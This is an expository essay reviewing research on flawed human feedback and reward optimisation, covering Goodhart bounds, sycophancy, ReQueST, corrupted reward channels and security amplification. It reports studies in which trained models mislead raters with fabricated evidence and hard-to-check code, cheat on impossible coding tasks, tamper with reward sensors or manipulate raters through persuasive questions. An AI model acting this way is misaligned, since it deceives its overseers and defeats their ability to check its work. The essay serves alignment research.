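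When choosing the best of *n* answers, *k* = *n*, because an answer can only win if it is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times *p*(*x*). If ε is one in 1,000, the bound for 10 draws is 1%, almost exactly the true figure. For 1,000 draws the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has its own *k*. In the ideal case, as Shapira and colleagues set it out, the trained model gives each answer with probability

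$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}$$

where *r* is the score, β measures the optimisation pressure and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all scores lie within a range of width *R*, no answer becomes more than *e*<sup>β*R*</sup> times likelier. For a range of 10 and β = 1, that is about 22,000, so errors that began as one answer in a million could reach 2.2%. Doubling β raises the limit to about 485 million, and the guarantee is gone.

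The bound also implies roughly how much checking a developer would need. To keep errors below 1% when *k* is 1,000, ε has to be below one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need about 300,000 random checks with no errors, done by people who don't share the raters' blind spots. Developers could instead cap *k*, though this limits how much good the selection can do.

### When a higher rating still means a better answer

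The bound covers the worst case, and selection usually does some good as well. To see how much, write the rating *U* as the true value *V* plus an error *X*:

$$U=V+X$$

Suppose first that *V* and *X* both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), are independent, and average zero. Then an answer with rating *u* has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

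where the σs are standard deviations. A higher rating always means a higher expected value. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 1,000 answers has an average rating of about 4.6, made up of 2.3 of true value and 2.3 of error. For the best of a million, the two parts are about 3.4 each. The winner is badly overrated and still much better than an ordinary answer.

This works because normal distributions thin out very fast. An answer rated 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The even split is about 72 billion times as likely, because two fairly rare values are much more probable here than one extremely rare value.

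Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the probability density of an error falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. But a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. So a rating of 10 now comes from a true value of 0 and an error of 10 about 17,000 times as often as from a true value of 5 and an error of 5.

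*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a program that accepts any answer rated above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target.) If the rating errors are independent of true value, and heavy-tailed enough compared with it, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers, even though the program rejects nearly every answer. If the errors have very light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted answers grows without limit.

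RLHF's penalty for drifting too far from the starting point doesn't prevent the bad outcome. The penalty usually measures Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much likelier each of the trained model's answers has become. Suppose one answer in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000 points, and training raises that to one in 1,000. The average rating rises by at least 1 point. Those answers have become a million times likelier, but they are so few that the KL divergence is only about 0.013. A developer watching that number would conclude that the model had hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high average rating and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

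The scores from two openly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed when tested on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. A separate search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for failures in models of that kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

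Independence is the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but make normally distributed errors on middling ones, with a standard deviation twice that of true value. Neither the errors nor the true values are heavy-tailed, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the rating threshold rises, nearly all the answers that clear it are middling ones that raters overrated, so the true value of the selected answers stops rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains an earlier result by Leo Gao and two co-workers, in which answers got worse as a model trained harder against a small reward model.

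Human ratings usually have a top mark, which rules out heavy tails but doesn't remove the problem. A strong enough search for high marks out of 10 returns only 10s, and their true value depends on what fraction of the possible 10s are deserved. The rater who gave the merged residents of the care home a 10 because they had no standard to judge by would add to the undeserved 10s.

### Why random mistakes in labels do less harm

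Suppose somebody adds twenty random labels to every correct label in a collection of handwritten digits. With ten digits to choose from, the right one gets about 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong one gets about 2, so the right answer is still the most common. Networks trained on digits with roughly this much noise can classify them well, though they need more examples. This works because the random labels don't all favour the same wrong answer.

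Now suppose that raters get almost everything right, but label a 1 as a 7 whenever it has a long upstroke. Far fewer labels are wrong, but the most common label for these 1s is 7, so a network that fits the data well will learn to label them 7. In a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, Yudkowsky argued more generally that the model that best predicts human ratings will also predict their systematic errors.

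Developers often check label quality by having several raters label the same item and distrusting labels on which they disagree. This can make matters worse by favouring labels that are mostly wrong. Two raters will agree 82% of the time about an answer that misleads 90% of raters, but only 52% of the time about a hard question that 60% of raters get right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters also work under the same conditions, so any bias those conditions cause may be correlated across raters and survive the usual agreement checks.

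A trained model may not exploit every error in its reward model. Christiano once imagined a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts what people will say might answer "apple", but one that recognises objects roughly as people do would not. The system a developer gets depends on how the training generalises. Language models learn most of their abilities by predicting text before anyone rates their answers, and in practice they don't try to bribe their raters. But a rater wouldn't believe a chatbot's offer of money anyway, and agreeing with the rater is easier and works better.

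### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues define it, means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their analysis traces it from the raters to the finished model. In a simplified version, a model agrees with the user's mistake in a share *p* of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores Δ higher than every answer that corrects the mistake. After training, the share *q* satisfies

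$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose *p* is 20% and Δ is 0.4, the gap a reward model learns if about 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. The model agrees with the mistake 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5, and 93% at β = 10, so a slight lean among raters can make the model agree almost every time. If the raters lean equally far the other way, the same training at β = 5 cuts agreement from 20% to about 3%. A model that never agreed with mistakes before this training still won't afterwards, whichever way the raters lean.

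When scores vary among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user, the gap between the two averages determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only if optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a higher average score for corrections. A developer who tests with weak optimisation may therefore see sycophancy fall, then find that it rises in the full training run.

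The raters' bias depends on what the user believes. Raters may favour a sceptical answer when the user is a sceptic and the opposite answer when the user is not. Training data that cover both sides of a dispute equally therefore don't cancel the bias, because the reward model learns to give high scores to answers that agree with the user.

To measure how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a false belief held by the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest, so for most questions in this test the ratings pushed the model towards the truth.

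A gap in a reward model could come from the raters' own preferences or from a poor fit to their ratings. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence for the first explanation from an analysis of existing preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. It found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Some raters may want to be kind to the user, while others may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

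In the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model so sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports as part of the evidence for their account. In those reports, OpenAI blames regressions of this kind on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. One episode can't separate the effect of those signals from that of everything else in an update, but it does show that a large developer can release a sycophantic model without trying to make it flatter users.

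Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simplified example, a penalty of 0.4 would exactly cancel the gap. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement that people convey by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues warn that if this program is imperfect, training against it would exploit its own systematic errors.

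### Getting wrong answers past the raters

Sycophantic answers please a user who already holds the mistaken view. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to raters who are trying to find the right one. The study used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

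For the questions, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing two simple tests. These tests stood in for human raters, because the researchers had seen raters rely on a few simple tests of their own.

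Real people then judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements. The false approvals in the table are wrong outputs that people judged correct, counted only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

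| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after training | Change in all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training the models made their answers hardly any more correct. With the first kind of reward, raters' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't stopped trying. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible raters.

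The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set, and the rater was certain it was correct. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the known solutions instead. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise.

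*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports, based on a review of the code, that the question task was badly set up. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, and another AI model estimated that more than 86% of these openings lacked the information needed to answer. The trained model could do little except guess and argue well. In the post's reproduction, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

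The critics then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Training now raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little but no longer got worse as its score rose. The original pattern seems to depend on details of the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't retrain that model or repeat any of the tests on people.

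This is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF raises false approvals by 24 points. When the reward model could check the answer, being right paid better than being persuasive. But the raters in the original experiment were real, most of them made more mistakes after training, and they had the passage in front of them. Training against a judge that couldn't check the answers had produced arguments that also misled people who could, at least within three minutes. (Wen and colleagues' first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either.)

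For value judgements, the faulty set-up may be more realistic than the repaired one. The critics repaired it by supplying the text that settled the question, but no such text exists for judging how good the care-home plan is.

The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in released products trained on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators. Users rate answers by whether they liked them, while annotators may have instructions and time to check, so annotators should give better labels on factual questions. Their advantage is probably smaller on questions that can't be checked.

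### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) extend the argument from single answers to whole research programmes. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe, and they assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Some of the work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

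Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. For example, an agent's reports might contain 90 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training then removes nine tenths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, the number reviewers catch falls from about 87 to about 10, which looks like a huge improvement. But the number they miss falls only from 13.5 to about 9.5, and the share of mistakes they miss rises from about one in seven to about half.

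The reports in this example have still improved, because the number of mistakes that get through has fallen or stayed the same for each kind. The argument that mistakes become concentrated where reviewers miss them doesn't by itself imply that reviewers miss more of them in total. For the total to rise, training would have to turn some obvious mistakes into subtle ones. If ten of the 90 obvious mistakes had become subtle, about 18 mistakes would now get through. This seems to have happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which stopped containing the errors people usually look for and failed in ways that people's tests didn't reveal.

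Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a person would make, which reviewers have had no practice spotting. The systems' mistakes may also be correlated, because the systems share training data and reward models. If ten reports all rest on the same wrong assumption, they provide little more evidence than one report, even though they look like ten separate pieces of evidence.

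So far the mistakes are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. An evaluator who knows that a task is impossible can tell that a claimed success is false without having to judge the work. The argument is about tasks that have no such check. Direct evidence is hard to collect for those tasks, because a successful deception of the reviewers looks the same in the records as good work.

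Other fields have recovered from shared errors of judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think people can't correct errors this way when the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Their conclusion applies less to systems whose failures are small and visible, because developers can learn from those failures and correct the ratings that led to them.

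## Asking people to label arbitrary situations

A reward model trained on ordinary answers has few labels for the strange answers that a strong search finds. Developers could get more by letting the learning program choose, or even construct, the cases that people label. Dai's fourth premise was that a robust rating function would need labels of this kind. Computer scientists have studied this way of collecting labels since the 1980s and have learned something about how much effort it takes and how it fails.

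### Why choosing the questions saves labels

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) defines a membership query as a request in which a learning program submits any possible input *x* and receives its label *c*(*x*), where *c* is the concept the program has to learn. The input doesn't have to come from real data.

Suppose a rater accepts any care-home plan that includes enough night nursing, and the program has to find the minimum, which lies between 0 and 1,000 hours a month. It can ask about a plan with 500 hours, then one at the middle of whichever half contains the minimum, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to less than an hour. If the plans were drawn at random, the program would need a thousand or more labels to get as close.

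Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries* applied this halving to neural networks. Their program took one input from inside a category and one from outside it, and searched along the line between them for a point on the category's boundary. If the inputs have *n* dimensions and the boundary is flat, *n* such points determine it. The program took an hour and a half to learn functions that standard training had failed to learn in 150 hours. Another program supplied the labels without error.

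This efficiency makes each answer more important. If the rater wrongly rejects the plan with 500 hours, the program discards the half of the range that contains the true minimum, and nine correct answers afterwards can't recover it. The questions also get closer to the boundary, where people are usually least sure.

Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof that constructed queries can't reduce the number of examples needed for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires few errors on inputs from an unknown source. Constructed queries don't reveal which inputs are common. If nearly all real plans differed from the minimum by a few minutes, knowing the minimum to the nearest hour would be of little use. This limit matters less when the danger comes from a search, because developers then need labels for the cases the search will reach, even if those cases are rare in ordinary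 life.

### Baum and Lang's experiment with people

Baum and Lang then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions, and reported the results in 1992. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question was about a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

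*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the procedure in more detail. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for each image as it flashed up, so they instead let people scan through the images between two digits with a mouse and click on the one that seemed barely recognisable.

The program did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional labelled digits. It also did worse than a rule that assigned every new image to whichever of the two starting digits it was closer to. The only human input to that rule was the two original labels, so using it would have given better results than using people's clicks. The program beat only a boundary drawn at a random angle through the midpoint between the two digits.

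Baum and Lang suggested that people were not competent to answer the question. Bary thinks many researchers drew too broad a lesson from this. Looking for the edge of recognisability is an unnatural task, and other kinds of question might suit people better. The program also couldn't use additional ordinary examples, as the standard methods did. These are good reasons not to dismiss queries in general, but the experiment still points to the danger that people may have no settled answer to the question a program would learn most from.

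Angluin and colleagues responded with two mathematical models of a fallible person. In one, the person answers "I don't know" about some inputs, and in the other, the person answers some inputs wrongly. An adversary chooses these inputs, and repeating a question always brings the same answer, so the wrong answers behave like systematic errors. They found programs that could still learn certain kinds of logical formula, in a time that depends partly on how many inputs get a wrong answer or an "I don't know". They also showed that if something can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers, it can be learned efficiently despite "I don't know" answers. They left open whether the reverse is true.

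These results are hard to apply to values. To cope with wrong answers, the programs also need someone who can produce a counterexample to their current theory whenever one exists. For a rating function, that person would have to find any situation it misjudged. In one version of the "I don't know" model, the finished program may classify the doubtful inputs in any way. This is harmless for a blur that nobody can identify as a 5 or a 7. But if a rating function gives a high score to situations that nobody can judge, a search for high-scoring situations will select them, so it would be safer to give them a low score.

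Another remedy is to keep the questions close to real cases. In Bary's "local" queries, the program changes one feature of an example it already has, such as a word in a sentence, and requests the new label. Bary reports that extra information of roughly this kind helped a program classify the sentiment of tweets from fewer examples. Local queries suit value judgements in one respect, because a rater reading the altered description will probably notice a small but important change, such as patients no longer consenting to a trial. However, local queries don't cover the cases far from known examples that a strong search can reach.

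*Textual Membership Queries* (2018) describes a way to construct questions in ordinary language. The researchers found the labelling so laborious that they replaced the human with a model, which was right on 86% to 95% of ordinary examples, depending on the task. Their experiments therefore can't show how people would respond to the constructed sentences.

### Digits that divide people

Image generators can now make boundary cases that look much more like real digits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections. They steered it towards images that one network rated about equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two networks confidently classified as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7. When they made images without the diffusion model,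 people often couldn't recognise them and answered almost at random. They also used a model trained on a separate group's judgements to discard images that people would probably not accept as digits.

Researchers asked 400 people to name the digit in 500 images each, and excluded 154 who did badly on a few check images. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or roughly six per image. On about half of the images, nearly everyone agreed. Disagreement depended heavily on which two digits an image was meant to resemble. People split between the two intended digits on more than 35% of the images meant to resemble 1 and 7, or 4 and 9, but on fewer than 3% of those meant to resemble 1 and 8.

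Six answers per image are too few to detect mild disagreement. If each person has a 10% chance of giving the minority answer, all six will give the majority answer 53% of the time. A split in the answers also doesn't mean that anybody is wrong, since a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no correct label.

At first, the networks' uncertainty didn't match people's well. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after training on people's answers. A developer could use a model like this to predict which questions will divide raters, then either drop those questions or treat the answers with caution. Such a model wouldn't flag a picture that misleads everyone in the same way.

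A model that predicts people's answers can also help someone steer those answers. Wei and colleagues fitted networks to 18 people, using about 500 answers from each, and generated images meant to make two particular people name different digits. Among the images that did split a pair between the two intended digits, the share on which each person gave the answer planned for them was about 12 percentage points higher than for images made without the individual models.

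### Hypothetical behaviour

Digits are single pictures, but a rater of AI systems may have to judge a whole course of action. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed a method called ReQueST for this. An agent that learns only from experience has to drive off a cliff to find out that cliffs are bad. ReQueST invents the drive and asks a person about it:

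1. The developers record behaviour in some environment, and train a generative model on it. The model can then predict what would follow from a given series of actions, and how plausible the whole sequence is.
2. A program uses this model to invent new sequences for a person to judge.
3. The person labels each step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program retrains a reward model on all the labels so far and invents new sequences. This continues until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
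5. An agent plans its actions using the reward model and the predictions of the generative model.

In step 2, the program looks for the sequence τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where *p*(τ) is the plausibility of the sequence, *J* measures how useful a label for it would be, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of *J*. One favours sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another favours sequences unlike those already labelled. The other two look for the highest and the lowest predicted reward.

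Asking people to label the situations with the highest predicted reward is the most relevant to Dai's argument, because it exposes the reward model's mistakes before an agent can exploit them. In a simple navigation task, an early reward model gave higher scores to positions further up and to the right, because the goal lay in that direction. The invented positions it scored highest were in the far corner of the map, well past the goal. After the user labelled these neutral, the highest-scoring positions moved to the goal. This is adversarial training, except that each attacked input gets a new label instead of a copy of the original input's label.

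With ReQueST, the reward model in that task learned to recognise every unsafe position although the agent had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap. When people could label only behaviour from the training environment, where the agent started far from the trap, the reward model learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions and the agent failed 75% of the time. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse.

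All the users were simulated by a program that looked up the true label, so they could not be confused, tired or misled. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a user is wrong.

ReQueST also depends on a good generative model. In a car-racing game, the program first produced sequences that nobody could have understood, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues had to start each sequence from a real scene and restrict how it could develop. The navigation task needed the opposite setting, because the program could find the trap only when allowed to propose implausible jumps. In a third task, the reward model had to handle digits it had no labels for, but the generative model had already been trained on pictures of all ten. A generative model has much less relevant training data for situations that nobody has recorded.

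### Real raters and a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform with no walls, and one of the apples was behind a gate. Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the platform while trying not to fall off. The generative model was trained on their 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames.

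A contractor then watched clips of invented behaviour and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 curves covered random behaviour. Another 200 covered clips that the program had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward. The whole set took 10 hours, and the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 curves.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. In all, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and those were all mistakes by the contractors who explored the platform. Rahtz and colleagues also tried simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral) instead of curves, and the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had hardly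 any good examples to learn from.

Most of the failures came from the generative model. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow, which was also the score for a view without apples, so "I don't know" was recorded as "neutral". This probably did little harm here, but it would let a planner treat an unintelligible future as no worse than an uneventful one, and better than one known to be unsafe.

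The contractors didn't have to make value judgements either, because their instructions specified what height to draw at each distance from an apple and where to draw the lowest value, near the edge. The experiment shows that people can supply enough labels for such a task, but it doesn't test whether they can tell good situations from bad ones. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states. They think this assumption is reasonable for current practical tasks but may fail for future systems, which might tamper with their own feedback in ways people can't recognise.

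### What the labels would cost

The time needed per label varied widely across these experiments. Most answers about the synthetic digits took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per curve, although their totals of 700 curves and 10 hours imply about 51 seconds. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had up to three minutes for a question about a long passage and up to ten minutes for a short program. A rater might need a working day to read a care-home plan, check its facts and discuss it.

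The table converts these times into working years of 1,800 hours, assuming one rater per case. It does this for one million labels and for 500 million, the number of images Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their most robust network.

| Case | Time per label | One million labels | 500 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digit | 1 second | 0.15 years | 77 years |
| Clip of invented behaviour | 51 seconds | 8 years | 4,000 years |
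| Question about a long passage | 3 minutes | 28 years | 14,000 years |
| Short program | 10 minutes | 93 years | 46,000 years |
| Care-home plan | 8 hours (assumed) | 4,400 years | 2.2 million years |

At $20 an hour, a million ten-minute labels would cost about $3.3 million, and a million day-long labels would cost $160 million. A large AI developer could afford either. Only day-long labels for 500 million cases, at $80 billion, seem unaffordable. Nobody knows how many labels a rating function for plans would need. The apple task needed only a few hundred curves, but its reward model had to learn little more than the distance to an apple and what an edge looks like.

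Waiting may be a bigger problem than money, because each batch of questions depends on the reward model trained on the previous batch. If training takes 1,000 rounds and raters need a day for each, it will take almost three years however many raters the developer hires. Building the generative model also takes human work. In the apple experiment, people spent 160 of the 170 hours exploring the platform and only 10 judging clips. A generative model for care homes would need records of what happened under many different plans, including some very bad ones.

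### Questions that mislead or change the rater

A rater judges what the program displays, which may differ from the situation. If *D*(*x*) is the text, picture or video that represents situation *x*, a rater in state *s* gives the rating *H*(*D*(*x*), *s*). Even a rater with perfect values can't take into account anything *D* leaves out.

Each clip in the apple experiment covered less than a second of the agent's time, so it could end just before a fall. A description of a care home leaves out far more. Suppose the display shows the residents' moods but not their injuries. Raters will then give the same rating to a cheerful home with few falls and an equally cheerful one with many, and a search will be no more likely to select the home with few. If neglecting falls frees money for things that cheer residents up, the search will select the home with many.

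A more realistic display leaves out less, but it also gives the program more ways to influence the rater. For example, a written plan can mention a man who is no longer lonely at night, while in an immersive simulation he could take the rater's hand and thank her. A program that maximises predicted ratings can improve the situation or just how it looks, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Developers could limit this influence by fixing the form of the display in advance, for instance as a table of facts in a set order. But they would then have to know which facts matter, which is part of what they wanted to learn from the raters.

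Questions can also change the person who answers them. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the wording of one disease problem affected how people answered the next. Some of Rahtz and colleagues' contractors reported mild motion sickness, caused by a delay in the interface. A long labelling job could affect people's values in a similar way. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the rater's state before question *t*, then

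$$s_{t+1}=g\big(s_t,\,D(x_t)\big)$$

where *g* describes what seeing the question does to her. Suppose each question raises her ratings by 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Nobody could detect this from a single answer, but after 500 questions her ratings would be 5 points higher. The total effect depends on the query distribution, meaning how often the program puts each kind of question to the rater. A program that keeps asking about its highest-scoring situations exposes her to a very odd selection of cases, which nobody chose with her interests in mind.

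Wei and colleagues mixed images of ordinary digits into the task to catch careless participants. A developer could similarly repeat a few familiar situations throughout a labelling job and stop if a rater's answers drifted. This would be only a partial safeguard, because it would miss a rater who still judged familiar cases as before but had changed her mind about strange ones.

Dai described the resulting dilemma in the 2018 discussion of human safety problems. An AI trying to help may face many choices it can't evaluate, and may not know how to ask a person about them without risking corrupting that person. If it is very cautious, it may be unable to decide or may settle for many poor options because they seem safe, but if it is less cautious, it may corrupt the person despite trying hard not to. Ordinary advisers face a mild form of this problem, since explaining an option usually means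 choosing what to emphasise. However, people have some experience of how other people influence them, and much less experience of questions constructed by a powerful search.

### Corrupt states

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed with Dai that people might make critical errors of judgement about situations they can't comprehend. Kosoy treats this as a special case of "corrupt states", an idea from work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions to a human adviser. This suggests that the agent should avoid such states rather than try to get correct labels in them. It would then need to know only where human judgement is unreliable, not what the right judgement would be. But it would have to know this before entering such a state, and Dai worries that people judge sensibly only in a small region with unclear borders.

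Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn when some of its feedback is corrupt. In their model each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s)=C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

where *C*<sub>*s*</sub> is whatever distorts the reward in that state. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The true reward for standing there is low.

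Without assumptions about *C*, the agent can't learn the true reward. Every world has a mirror image, where a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1 and the distortion is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent will behave identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two will add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how far it falls short of an agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum possible.

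Even if only a few states are corrupt, two kinds of idealised agent can still do almost as badly as possible, including one that knows its observations may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. This is because the only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state. For example, the robot can learn about the shower's reward only from a sensor that is short-circuiting in the shower.

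An agent can do better when it receives feedback about one state while it is in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Stories provide it, for instance, because people can describe a situation without being in it. Suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the agent can travel between all the states. It can then learn the true reward of every state, in a finite expected time, if for each state at least one of these conditions holds:

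- it can observe the state's reward from some state that the designers have made safe from corruption, or
- it can observe the state's reward from more than 2*q* different states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Suppose the care-home companion has warped people's judgement in at most two towns, but nobody knows which. If people in five towns rate life with the companion, at least three towns will give the correct rating and outvote the others. The first condition would apply if the developer knew of a town that the companion had never reached.

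The proof assumes that an error depends on where the feedback comes from, and that ratings from uncorrupted places are correct about everything. These assumptions fit a broken sensor and, to some extent, a rater whom the companion has changed, but not a bias that people everywhere share. If the story of the lonely man sways raters in all five towns, all five are corrupt and the vote returns the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

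ReQueST collects decoupled feedback, because a person judges states that the agent hasn't entered. Rahtz and colleagues saw the benefit in a second version of their apple task, where the distance between two blocks determined the reward that a standard agent received. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because moving the blocks didn't change the contractor's curves.

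Asking people to label arbitrary situations protects them from what the agent does in the world, but not from the questions themselves. In Everitt and colleagues' model, observing a reward doesn't corrupt a safe state. But a rater's state includes what she has just read, so a persuasive enough question can corrupt it while she is answering. A program that sends the same question to raters in five towns can corrupt all of them at once.

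## Oversight methods built to tolerate some human error

Developers could protect raters from persuasive questions by splitting each question into pieces and showing each rater a piece too small to persuade them. They could also have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's argument. Both methods still rely on human judgements, but they are meant to work even if some of those judgements are wrong.

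### Splitting a question into small pieces

The first method is security amplification, which Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes as combining people, or AI systems trained to imitate them, into a group that is harder to attack than any single member. An attack here is a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, for example by convincing them to sabotage the work. A group can cope with a member who behaves badly at random on one day in a million, but an argument that turns one person against the project will also turn ten copies of that person.

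The group does this by splitting questions up. Each member reads one small piece, answers it or splits it further, and passes the result back. For the care-home plan, one member might look up how far away the nearest nurse is, and another might work out how many falls to expect there. Nobody reads the moving story about the lonely man, and whoever weighs the plan's benefits learns only that one resident reports feeling less lonely.

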